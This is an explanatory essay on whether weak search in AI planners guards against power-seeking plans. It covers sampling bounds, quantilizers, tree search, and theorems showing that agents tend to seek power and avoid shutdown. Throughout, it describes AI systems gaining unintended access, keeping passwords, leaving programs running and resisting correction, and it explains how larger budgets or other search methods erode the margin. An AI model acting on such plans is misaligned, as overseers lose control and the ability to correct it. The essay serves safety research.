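# Weak search as a safety margin for AI planners, and the risk of compute overhang

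## How a planning agent searches, and what its budget limits

A planning agent is an AI system that tests possible plans on a model of its surroundings and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. Some robots and other game-playing systems now do too, and software agents that run on language models do a looser version of it. None can examine every possible plan. Each has a search budget, the amount of computation it may use on a decision or a task, and it cannot choose a plan that its search never produced.

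Some people think weak search can make a planning agent safer. A few of the plans that would serve the agent's objective may involve taking money, computers or access that nobody meant it to have, or preventing people from correcting it. If those plans are elaborate enough, a weak search may miss them, and the agent will behave well even though behaving badly would have served its objective better. The risk is that somebody later gives the same system more computing power and the search starts to find them. This unused room for improvement is called compute overhang. How seriously to take the safety argument or the risk depends on how the search works and what exactly the budget limits.

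### One decision, taken apart

The parts of a planning agent are easy to tell apart in a robot arm. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one that grasps and moves objects on a table. Its operator supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new spot. An encoder, a neural network that condenses images into lists of numbers, processes both this photograph and the current camera view. The world model has learned to predict the effects of actions. Given the current view's numbers and a proposed gripper movement, it computes the numbers that the camera view should yield afterwards. The objective measures the distance between these predicted numbers and those for the goal photograph. The planner proposes movements, runs each one through the world model, and chooses the one with the smallest distance. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

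Most planners look more than one move ahead. The number of steps they predict is the planning horizon, $H$. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the task as a search for the action sequence $a_1, \dots, a_H$ that minimises

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the state that the world model predicts after the last action and $z_g$ is the goal in the same code. The weights of the world model stay fixed throughout. So whatever a larger budget adds to such an agent, it adds without any learning.

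The agent usually carries out only the first action or first few actions of its plan, then plans again from what it now observes. Engineers call this model predictive control. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats replanning as crucial because new observations let the controller correct errors in the earlier plan.

### Three ways to search

The simplest search draws action sequences at random, scores them all and keeps the best. One planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) comes close to this. For a navigation task, it draws 120 candidates and stops after one round. This is enough because the researchers assume a straight path, so the planner only has to choose one movement for the next two seconds. With random sampling, the budget is the number of draws. The proposal distribution sets how likely the planner is to draw each candidate before it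 has scored any.

Local trajectory optimisation uses its budget to improve a guess. A common form is the cross-entropy method, which starts from a bell curve over action sequences. With the settings in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), the planner draws 300 sequences of five actions, predicts where each one leads, keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal, and refits the bell curve to those 30. After 30 rounds it returns the centre of the curve as its plan. With $P$ candidates, horizon $H$ and $T$ rounds, the world model runs $P \times H \times T$ times, or 300 × 5 × 30 = 45,000 times for one plan at these settings. *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for the LeWorldModel planner, and found that these runs took up between 93% and 99.9% of the planning time on three world models.

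*Bilinear World Models* (2026) points out that the cross-entropy method treats the world model as a black box. Gradient methods use the model's internals to compute how a slight change in each action would shift the predicted end state, then adjust the actions to improve that state. The baseline planner in *WARP-JEPA* (2026) refines a set of sampled guesses this way for at most 90 rounds.

Both methods search locally. As the bell curve narrows, sampling becomes very unlikely to produce a plan quite different from the current best ones, and gradient descent only moves downhill from its current guess. Extra rounds mostly refine the plans already found. Using the same compute for more starting guesses widens the search, but neither approach guarantees finding the best plan overall.

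Monte Carlo tree search suits problems with distinct moves, such as Go. It grows a tree with the present position at the root and a branch for each move. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a single simulation. The program follows the tree down from the root, favouring moves that have done well or that it has hardly tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and plays on from there to get a result. It then uses the result to update the statistics of every move on the path back to the root. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has explored most.

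Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, a system from the company DeepMind that learns the world model and also learns two guides for the search. One is a policy, which rates moves before any search takes place. The other is a value function, an estimate of how good a position will prove in the long run, which spares the program from playing on to the end. Systems of this family typically follow the move with the highest value of

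$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of move $a$ in position $s$ so far, $P$ is the policy's rating, the two $N$s count visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ is a constant. A move that the policy rates near zero hardly gets a visit until $N(s)$ is large or the other moves disappoint.

MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. *MiniZero* (2023) trained a variant with as few as two simulations per move. Each simulation adds to the same search tree, so the program can stop at any point and still have a move to play, and raising the budget means changing one number.

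### What "limited" can mean

A budget can limit the number of plans an agent considers, the depth of each plan, the time per decision or the total compute over a task. An argument that holds for one of these limits may fail for another.

The number of plans an agent examines means little unless we also know how far ahead they reach and how they were proposed. The *V-JEPA 2* arm examined 800 candidate movements in each of ten rounds for every action it took, but it looked only one action ahead. It could pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere because the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate steps. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested simulated robot arms with a planner that scored hundreds of blind candidates at every step. With nearby intermediate targets to aim at, it succeeded in 76% of episodes. When a robot policy already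 trained on such tasks proposed just eight sequences per step for the world model to choose from, the success rate was 77%, against 65% for the policy alone.

How far ahead the planner looks is a separate limit. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, *LeWAM* (2026) reports that a cross-entropy planner's success rate fell from 68.7% when the goal was 25 steps away to 2.7% when it was 100 steps away. That drop could have come from the planner's short horizon or from accumulated prediction errors. Alrasheed and colleagues isolated the effect of the short horizon on their own tasks by replacing the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. The success rate of a planner that looked five steps ahead still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. With the learned model, making the predictor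 81 times larger did not extend the planner's useful range.

With the same computation, looking further ahead improved the result from 30% for the five-step planner to 47% for a thirty-step planner. The thirty-step planner's plans were six times as long, so it could try only about a sixth as many. A cap on computation therefore does not determine how far ahead a planner looks, because an engineer can have it try fewer, longer plans.

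Prediction errors also limit how deep a planner can usefully search, because each prediction builds on the previous one. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that MuZero's predictions generally become less accurate the more steps it unrolls, and that very large search trees can make it play worse. With a good value function, though, a planner can look only three steps ahead and still favour a move whose benefit comes after fifty.

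A planner that controls a moving robot or plays chess on a clock has limited time per decision. How many plans it can consider in that time depends on its hardware and on how much computation its world model requires. On one graphics card, the *V-JEPA 2* planner needed 16 seconds per action. A rival that made its predictions with Cosmos, a video-generation model, needed four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports that real-time planning with a large world model took at least 16 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips for 128 parallel rollouts, even after drastic steps to reduce the computation. The researchers instead trained a policy in advance, so that the robot needed no search at run time.

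A time limit in seconds also allows more search as chips get faster, even if the planner's settings stay the same. Zhu and colleagues designed a planner and a chip together, and the pair runs 1.28 to 1.80 times faster than a conventional accelerator of the same area.

The total compute for a task is the budget per decision times the number of decisions. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* the agent plans at most twice per episode, so it runs its world model at most 90,000 times. The planner of Alrasheed and colleagues plans again after every step, up to 100 times per episode. Whether many small searches add up to a large one depends on what the agent keeps between them. The point-cloud planner starts each search from scratch. An agent that stored its intermediate findings could in principle spread one long search over a hundred decisions, and a cap on compute per decision would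 not prevent this.

### Language-model agents are a looser case

In all these systems, an engineer can identify the world model, the objective and the search, and can find the search budget in the settings. These parts are harder to separate in agents built on large language models, which are networks that learn to continue text and that developers now often train to reason at length before answering.

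The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the language model as planner and controller inside a loop. The agent observes, retrieves stored information, proposes an action, checks it and executes it. Limits on time, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments in which such models read and write) bound the loop. But the model proposes, predicts and evaluates with the same weights and in the same stretch of text, so a single sentence of reasoning may raise an option, predict its result and drop it. A token limit sets no planning horizon, because ten thousand tokens might cover one plan in detail or forty in passing. Some developers wrap an explicit search around the model, for instance by sampling several answers and ranking them or by exploring a tree of partial solutions, which makes it meaningful again to count the options considered.

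It is hard to tell from the outside when a language model is planning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) counted MuZero as a planner but left the question open for systems like GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, because a system's text may not show how the system produced it. Current reasoning models write out many intermediate steps, so describing them as searching is more natural than it was in 2021, though still inexact.

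Most recent measurements of the effect of extra inference compute (computation spent on running a trained system) come from language-model agents, while the clearest arguments about search concern explicit planners. Using a finding about tokens as evidence for or against a claim about numbers of plans therefore requires some care.

### Power-seeking and instrumental convergence

A power-seeking plan is one that gains or keeps resources, access or freedom from correction beyond what the task's users intended. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. In his example, an AI system runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objective, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. Cutting off the town is harmful but not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to calculate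 electricity flows better, or if it resisted the engineers who came to take the grid back.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means serve many different goals, so agents with little else in common would have reason to pursue them. Carlsmith takes his list of these means from Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's abilities, and acquiring better technology and more resources. He says the claim holds by default, provided the agent has a flawed objective, plans in pursuit of it, and has a world model that represents the consequences of gaining power over people and the real environment. An objective can also rule out certain means.

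The condition about the world model excludes many planners. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, models only the board, so it would not find a plan for acquiring computers however large its search budget. The harder case is a planner whose world model covers computers, money and the people who might switch it off, and whose objective would give a high score to a plan for controlling them, but whose search has never found one. How safe is such a planner if it is harmless only because it does not find certain plans?

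## Why a weak search may miss power-seeking plans

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists the conditions that an AI system must meet before it seeks power. One is that it must consider a power-seeking plan, which he calls a "rogue option", and a weak search may never find one. The system must also search over plans, its behaviour must come from that search, and it must stay with a plan long enough to carry it out. It must care about some outcome far enough ahead for power to be useful, and seeking power must look better to it, all things considered, than the best alternative.

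A search can leave out a rogue option for two different reasons, and Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, gives an example of each. Someone fetching a colleague's coffee does not consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. A sociopath who feels no guilt may never think of robbing his elderly neighbour, although the robbery would pay and he would do it if he thought of it. More thinking would not make the first person dangerous, but the neighbour is safe only as long as the sociopath does not think of robbing him.

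Weak search offers safety because the planner overlooks power-seeking plans that would be useful to it. Carlsmith finds this the more worrying kind of safety to rely on, because it requires a superintelligent AI to keep making mistakes by its own lights. But he is writing about systems far more capable than people, and it would be surprising if such a system kept overlooking something so useful. A planner that tries only a few thousand plans out of many millions routinely overlooks nearly all of them. For the simplest kind of search, we can calculate how likely it is to overlook plans of a particular kind.

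### The sampling bound

Take a planner that draws $N$ plans independently from its proposal distribution, predicts where each one leads and picks one. Call the class of power-seeking plans $B$, and let $p$ be the probability that a single draw falls in $B$. The planner can pick a plan from $B$ only if at least one of its draws fell there, so

$$P(\text{choice in } B) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np.$$

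The middle term is the chance that at least one of the $N$ draws is in $B$. The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

The objective does not appear in this derivation, so the bound holds even for a planner whose objective ranks every power-seeking plan above every honest one, or whose world model wrongly predicts that everyone will approve of it seizing a data centre. In these worst cases the planner picks from $B$ whenever any candidate is in $B$, and the first inequality becomes an equality. The argument is attractive because it does not require solving the hard problem of giving an AI system the right goals. Applying the bound requires knowing only how the planner generates its candidates and how many it generates.

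They do need to know it well, because $p$ is easy to misjudge. It is the total probability of every plan in the class, so a thousand different routes to the same power all add to it. The limit $Np$ also assumes that $p$ stays the same from draw to draw. A planner that adjusts its proposals based on earlier results may have a much higher or lower chance of reaching $B$ on its last draw than on its first. Finally, $Np$ covers only a single search. Over $M$ searches the limit is $MNp$, which can be large for a product that runs all day in many copies.

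### Eight exact steps

Suppose a planner has 10 actions to choose from at each step and proposes eight-action sequences uniformly at random. There are $10^8$ such sequences. If only one of them is a power-seeking plan, each proposal has probability $p = 10^{-8}$ of being that plan.

| Plans sampled | Bound $Np$ | Actual chance that the planner comes across the plan |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.01% | 0.01% |
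| $10^6$ | 1% | 1.0% |
| $10^7$ | 10% | 9.5% |
| $10^8$ | 100% | 63% |
| $10^9$ | no limit | 99.995% |

With 10,000 samples, the planner has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the plan. With 100 million samples, the chance is about 63% if the objective favours the plan. The planner's safety margin is the ratio between these two budgets, which is 10,000. It takes only about 13 doublings of the budget to use up that margin. If the plan needed a ninth exact step, the margin would be ten times as wide, which adds a little over three doublings.

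This result depends largely on the plan requiring one exact sequence. If the eight actions are all different and work in any order, the planner has 40,320 ways to get them right instead of one. Then $p$ rises to about 0.0004, and a planner with the same 10,000 samples finds a working version 98% of the time. A plan that tolerates variation can therefore be easy to find, even if it is just as long and intricate to describe.

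Repetition also reduces the margin. An agent that runs a fresh search of 10,000 plans for each of 1,000 decisions draws ten million plans in total. If the same opportunity is open every time, the agent has a 9.5% chance of finding the plan, and over 10,000 decisions the chance rises to 63%. A developer who relies on the bound should therefore calculate it over every search that all copies of the system will ever run.

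### Limits by design: quantilizers

Some researchers have proposed deliberately building such a limit into an agent. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, described an agent of this kind in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. An agent that pursues such an incomplete objective as hard as it can may well arrive at something its operators would hate.

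Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey defines a $q$-quantilizer as an agent that takes a random action from the top $q$ proportion of a base distribution, after ranking the actions by expected utility. A 0.01-quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best hundredth. The base distribution might be the way people usually do the task. Since the agent only ever discards actions and then picks among the rest in proportion to their original probabilities, it can make any class of actions at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. For our class $B$ this gives

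$$P(\text{choice in } B) \;\le\; \frac{p}{q}.$$

This is the sampling bound with $1/q$ in place of $N$. The same reasoning limits the average harm from effects that the objective leaves out. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much of this harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. MIRI gives the same figures. Picking the best of $N$ random samples has a matching guarantee, because the harm from the chosen plan cannot exceed the total harm from all $N$ samples. So a planner that picks the best of 10 plans has the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer with the same base distribution.

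A quantilizer and a sampling planner respond differently to added computing power. A quantilizer can use it to identify the top hundredth of actions more accurately, but its factor stays at 100 until someone changes $q$. A sampling planner's factor is $N$, so it rises with every increase in the budget, including increases that nobody thinks of as a safety decision.

The base distributions also differ. If a quantilizer starts from human behaviour, $p$ is small because people seldom try to seize power while doing their jobs. Carey adds that a teacher who writes down an objective may forget to penalise some failures, but is less likely to forget mistakes he often makes, which is another reason to start from human behaviour. Random sequences of actions don't offer this reassurance. A random planner seldom proposes an elaborate seizure of power because few random sequences amount to one, but it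 may propose crude accidents that no person would consider.

Telling an agent to stop at a good enough result does not work as well as either method. *Mild optimization*, an article on the LessWrong wiki, describes an agent that is told to paint one car pink and may accept any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95. Extreme policies also meet that threshold. The agent could replace itself with one that maximises its score without restraint, since the car would still get painted. A quantilizer is less prone to this because building such an optimiser would be very unusual under its base distribution. Users of a weak planner should consider the same possibility when deciding which plans to count in $B$. A plan to start a larger search may take only a step or two, and the first planner's small budget gives no protection if that search finds a way to gain power.

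MIRI also says that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The eight-step example shows one way repetition can go wrong. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses each of the eight actions separately, from a base distribution that gives all ten actions equal weight, the top tenth is a single action. The agent is then certain to complete the whole plan if the objective rates the next power-seeking step highest every time. A planner that scored single actions could also complete the plan, after scoring only 80 actions.

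The 100 million sequences are therefore an obstacle only if the power-seeking plan shows no advantage until most of it is in place. If every step already looks like progress, a planner can find the plan one step at a time. Most practical planners use signs of progress to guide their search in some way, so whether they miss a plan depends on whether those signs lead to it.

### Local search stays near its first guess

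The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* shows how narrow a working search can be. Each search runs ten rounds of 800 candidates, starting from bell curves centred on zero, meaning no movement. *V-JEPA 2* also caps each movement at about 13 centimetres, because larger ones are unlike most of the world model's training data. All 8,000 candidates therefore lie in a small region around the arm's current position.

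Within that region, a local search works well. For one reaching task, the researchers plotted the predicted distance to the goal over a range of possible movements and found a fairly smooth surface with its lowest point near the correct movement. Moving downhill from almost any starting guess led to about the same place. A quite different kind of plan would be another low point in a much larger space of plans, and a local search would not reach it because the plans in between are predicted to do worse.

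The cross-entropy method, which this planner uses, scatters its first guesses, so it has some chance of landing in another valley, but that chance falls quickly as the search narrows. Suppose its proposals follow a bell curve along a single dimension, and all the dangerous plans lie more than three standard deviations out on one side. Each draw has about a 1 in 740 chance of landing there, so a first round of 800 draws probably includes one. If the planner then halves the standard deviation and keeps the same centre, those plans lie more than six standard deviations out, and the chance that a second round of 800 draws includes one is less than one in a million.

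A planner may sample a power-seeking plan in the first round, give it the top score and still do something else. If it refits the curve to its best 30 candidates, a single outlier pulls the centre only a thirtieth of the way towards itself. The planner finally returns the centre, which may be far from the best plan it examined.

Such planners are particularly bad at finding plans that involve detours. To move a cup when given only a photograph of the final scene, a robot arm must first reach for the cup, which by itself makes the scene look little more like the photograph. *V-JEPA 2* calls such tasks non-greedy and says that they require a long planning horizon, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with that horizon. Many power-seeking plans also involve detours, because an agent that first acquires a server, a password or an ally is initially no closer to finishing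 its task. A planner that needs photographs of the intermediate steps to move a cup is very unlikely to find a plan that first requires access to somebody's bank account.

But doublings of compute are a poor measure of this protection. Extra rounds widen a local search so little that the safety margin may look enormous, yet a better first guess can eliminate it without any extra computation. *V-JEPA 2* suggests training a policy to supply first guesses so that planning takes less computation, and learned proposals of that kind change the odds of finding dangerous plans as well as useful ones.

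### Tree search and branches that start badly

Monte Carlo tree search does not settle on one region in this way, and in its basic form it returns to every branch sooner or later. With the common rule known as UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), the program takes the branch with the highest value of

$$\bar X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the branch's average result so far, $n_i$ is the number of visits to the branch and $n$ the number of visits to the position it starts from. The second term is a bonus for neglected branches. It grows while the program looks elsewhere, so no branch stays neglected for ever. The wait can be extremely long, however.

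Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a bad case for a search program. The program faces up to 20 choices in a row between stopping and continuing. Stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 0.95, and the reward for stopping falls by 0.05 at each later choice. If the program continues every time, it gets 1, the highest reward in the tree. Until it reaches that reward, each step along the best path leads to lower visible rewards.

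We can count how many simulations UCT needs before it first reaches the prize. Until then, leaving has always paid more on average than going on, so at every choice the program leaves at least as often as it goes on. Each position must therefore get at least twice as many visits as the next one along the path, and over the whole path this already comes to $2^{20}$, or about a million. Higher up, an inequality that Coquelin and Munos derived becomes much more severe. If the position at depth $d$ gets $n_d$ visits, the one before it must get at least about

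$$n_{d-1} \ge e^{\,n_d/(2D^2)},$$

with $D = 20$ in this case. By doubling alone, the position seven steps from the start needs 8,192 visits. By the inequality, the one before it needs about 28,000, the next more than $10^{15}$, and the next a number with over 800 billion digits, with four positions still to go before the start of the tree.

Coquelin and Munos illustrate their result with a different figure, at least $10^{156837}$ rounds at depth 20 for a variant of UCT with a larger bonus. That figure is unreliable because the paper adds the powers of $D$ as 1 + 2 + 3 + ... instead of 1 + 2 + 4 + .... The conclusion that no conceivable budget would be enough still holds for the ordinary rule.

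A power-seeking plan could easily leave an agent worse off unless it succeeds completely. An agent that probes a network for an hour and then gives up has an hour less for its task, and one that gives up after two hours has lost two. A planner that judges branches by their average results will keep returning to the honest alternative, because most of the simulations that begin with probing the network end badly.

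However, the tree has only about a million end points, so a program that tried them all in order would find the prize on an ordinary laptop. The plan was hard to find because of how UCT searches, and a programmer can remove the protection by switching to another search method, without buying more chips. Coquelin and Munos wrote their paper to propose such methods.

Their tree is an artificial worst case, but something like it also occurs in chess, which was not designed to defeat the algorithm. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied traps, positions that a player enters with one plausible but unfortunate move and from which the opponent can force a win. The level of a trap is the depth of that forced win. Traps were common even in expert games. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, roughly 12% of the positions after 47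 half-moves had a shallow trap one move away.

UCT detected traps at level 3 but tended to miss them from level 5 on. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, it rated the move into one level-5 trap −0.066 and its top-rated move −0.056. To test whether UCT had just not examined the trap often enough, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside it, so that every simulation passed through. They allowed up to ten times as many positions as it takes to find the trap with minimax, the traditional method that checks every reply to a fixed depth. The rating of the level-5 trap still did not fall below −0.15. UCT found the level-7 trap in some runs, after about five times the effort of minimax, and missed it in others. It had spent most of its time on promising lines much deeper than the short win it was missing.

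Like the eight-step plan, a forced win works only if the player finds the right move each time. So the chess results are evidence that a planner can miss such a line even when the line is short and the search budget is large. They also suggest that the planner can still be good at its work. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) reports chess games between UCT and minimax programs that had no chess knowledge beyond the rules and examined about as many positions as UCT did. UCT had a success rate of 94% against a version that looked four half-moves ahead and 96% against one that looked six ahead.

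It is less clear how far this carries over to power-seeking. On artificial game trees with a hidden winning strategy, Ramanujan and colleagues found that UCT's search time grows exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. They attribute this partly to the opponent, whose constantly changing replies keep the search from settling, and say that a search without an opponent would not have this problem. People who might notice and stop a power-seeking agent are something like an opponent, but nobody resists most of the steps in such a plan. Coquelin and Munos's tree has no opponent, and the delay in its search comes entirely from the order of the payoffs.

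A weak search also makes accidents more likely, even where it makes power-seeking less likely. In those chess positions, UCT missed how its own move would lose the game. Similarly, a planner that overlooks short, narrow lines will overlook some of the ways an ordinary plan can go wrong.

### How far apart useful and dangerous plans must lie

So far $p$ has stood for the dangerous plans alone. But a planner that finds no dangerous plans because it finds nothing much at all is of no use to anyone. Write $p_u$ for the probability that a single draw is a useful plan, one that does the task well enough, and $p_d$ for the probability that it is a dangerous one. A sampling planner is both useful and safe if

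$$\frac{1}{p_u} \;\ll\; N \;\ll\; \frac{1}{p_d}.$$

Such a budget exists only if dangerous plans are much rarer among the proposals than useful ones. The whole safety argument depends on this assumption, and the bound provides no evidence for it.

In the eight-step example, a search budget can be both useful and safe if the useful plan is short enough. If that plan takes three exact steps, then $p_u$ is one in a thousand, and a planner with 10,000 samples finds it more than 99.99% of the time, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the dangerous plan. Even a million samples would keep that chance at 1%. If the task is harder and the useful plan takes seven exact steps, the planner needs about 30 million samples to find it 95% of the time. With that budget, it also finds the eight-step dangerous plan 26% of the time. No budget is then both useful and safe, even though the dangerous plan is as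 complex as before.

One reason to expect a wide gap in practice is that engineers work hard to make useful plans easy to find. The photographs of intermediate steps and the cap on movements in *V-JEPA 2* steer the search towards the task, and nobody does the same for plans to take over the laboratory. Passwords, permissions and human supervisors also add steps to a plan for gaining power. Deadlines can make such a plan impractical. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system has ten minutes to finish some code. Extra computing power would be useful in principle, but the system may not have time to hack into any.

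Instrumental convergence is a reason to think that even a weak search could find power-seeking plans. If power helps with almost any objective, there are probably many plans for getting it, and $p_d$ is the sum over all of them. Carlsmith points out that in the classic arguments for AI takeover, the system has a wide variety of easy routes to power. Such a system could find one of them even if each is rare. The length of a plan also depends on how much power it seeks. A takeover of a country may need hundreds of steps that all go right, but an agent can keep access that nobody meant it to have by copying a password for later or leaving a program running after its task has ended, and these plans can be as short as the useful ones.

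The gap also depends on what counts as a step and on where the proposals come from. An eight-step plan may shrink to two likely steps if renting a server is a single action, or if the planner has learned from people which sequences tend to succeed.

Carlsmith does not expect highly capable planners to keep missing rogue options. Companies want AI systems that can run a research project or a business, and he thinks such a system would by default search a wide range of creative plans and understand what power is good for. He grants that an aligned system might never consider rogue plans, and that systems lacking some of the dangerous traits could do much useful work. The case for weak search is therefore strongest for planners with narrow, easy tasks, and it weakens as tasks get harder, which is also when developers have the most reason to raise the search budget.

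## How a small search budget can still lead to power-seeking

A weak search offers little protection if power-seeking plans are common among the plans it comes across. Several theorems give us reason to expect this, at least for agents whose goals we know nothing about. The earliest apply to agents that always find the best plan. Later ones cover much weaker decision-makers, under a condition that some planners with small budgets don't meet.

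### Theorems about perfect planners

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with a simplified world that has a finite number of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions and gets a reward in each state it visits. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state $s$ is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

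$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't affect the reward for the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite.

In this model, a shut-down agent stays in one state forever. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent in a room with two states can settle in whichever has the higher reward, so its power is 2/3.

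The main result concerns an agent choosing between two actions. The first action opens up a set of possible futures, and the second opens up a set with the same structure and perhaps some further futures. The agent can reach these futures only by taking one of the two actions now. Across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, the second action is optimal at least as often as the first, whatever the discount rate. A similar result holds for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. They tend to avoid any given dead end, including shutdown, which is usually a dead end in such models.

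Even here, gaining power is not always worthwhile. In a small example from Turner and colleagues, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

### Power for an agent that cannot find everything

Turner and colleagues' first definition of power assumes a perfect planner, which can use every option it has. In an appendix to the same paper, they note that this definition gives you the power to win the lottery, since some sequence of choices would have you buy the winning ticket, though nobody would say you have that power. So they define a second kind of power, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about.

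In their example, an agent chooses left or right, then picks from an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half of those actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a first end state, one leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random soon learns how to reach both end states on the left and the third on the right, but it will almost never discover the other two.

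If we again draw the rewards at random between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ end states is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. A perfect planner therefore has more power on the right, where the best of its three options is worth 3/4 on average, than on the left, where the best of two is worth 2/3. The agent that explored at random has only one option on the right, worth 1/2 on average, so it has more power on the left.

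Weak search changes which kind of power is useful to an agent. The two hidden end states are like an elaborate takeover, which a weak planner has no reason to prepare for because it doesn't know how to carry one out. The end states on the left are like a password it already knows how to use. But the appendix contains only a definition and an example, and doesn't prove a general tendency for agents of this kind.

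### Decision rules that somebody can retarget

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable parameter $\theta$, which for a planner could be its objective. Let $P(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the rule chooses an outcome from the set $A$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameter turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

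$$P(A \mid \theta) > P(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; P(B \mid \phi\theta) > P(A \mid \phi\theta).$$

If a rule meets this condition, among all the rearranged versions of any setting, at least as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $n$ different rearrangements each turn settings that favour $A$ into settings that favour $B$, and never produce the same setting twice, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$.

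Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of the six and survival in the other four, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

The decision rule need not be clever. A rule that picks an outcome at random survives two times in three, whatever its objective. A planner that draws two outcomes at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the better one favours survival under the same four orders as a perfect planner and death under the same two. In a world this small, cutting the search budget does not remove the tendency to survive. Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency also holds for a simple learning program that tries out actions and then sticks with the one that seems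 to give the most reward. It does not hold for a rule that always runs into the ghost, because no change of parameter can retarget that rule.

A planner's tendency to seek power also depends on whether its objective rates immediate actions or their later results. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four of them lead to death and only climbing down a ladder avoids it. Most objectives that rate final outcomes favour the ladder, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Most objectives that rate the five actions favour one of the other four, and the player dies. A planner that looks only one step ahead and has no estimate of what comes later may therefore tend to lose power.

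### Planners that never propose a distant plan

Montezuma's Revenge also shows how a weak agent can fail the condition. DQN, an early learning algorithm for Atari games, never leaves the first room. Turner and Tadepalli consider objectives that give fixed rewards for items such as keys and swords, and DQN doesn't learn to visit another room under any of them. It therefore can't be retargeted to leave the first room, so the theorem does not apply.

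For a sampling planner, we can calculate a search budget below which the theorem does not apply. Let $B$ be the power-seeking plans and $A$ all the others. By the sampling bound, the planner picks from $B$ with probability at most $Np$ under every objective. As long as $Np$ is below one half, no objective makes $B$ more likely than $A$, so the planner is not retargetable to $B$. In the example with eight exact steps and ten possible actions at each, the chance of finding the dangerous plan is about 1 in 10,000 with 10,000 samples, and reaches one half only at about 69 million.

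But the planner is exempt from the theorem only for plans it rarely proposes. Turner and Tadepalli also imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If it stays in the first room, where there is only a key, its objective must value the key above the sword. If the two values are swapped, it goes to get the sword. Yet this algorithm may be unable to finish the game. Similarly, a planner that could never find a plan for a takeover might easily find a way to leave a program running after its task has ended.

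Turner and Tadepalli give much the same explanation for why the learning agents of their day were harmless. Those agents would have had reason to resist being switched off, but they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to do so. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this protection will disappear as algorithms become more capable.

### Objections to the theorems

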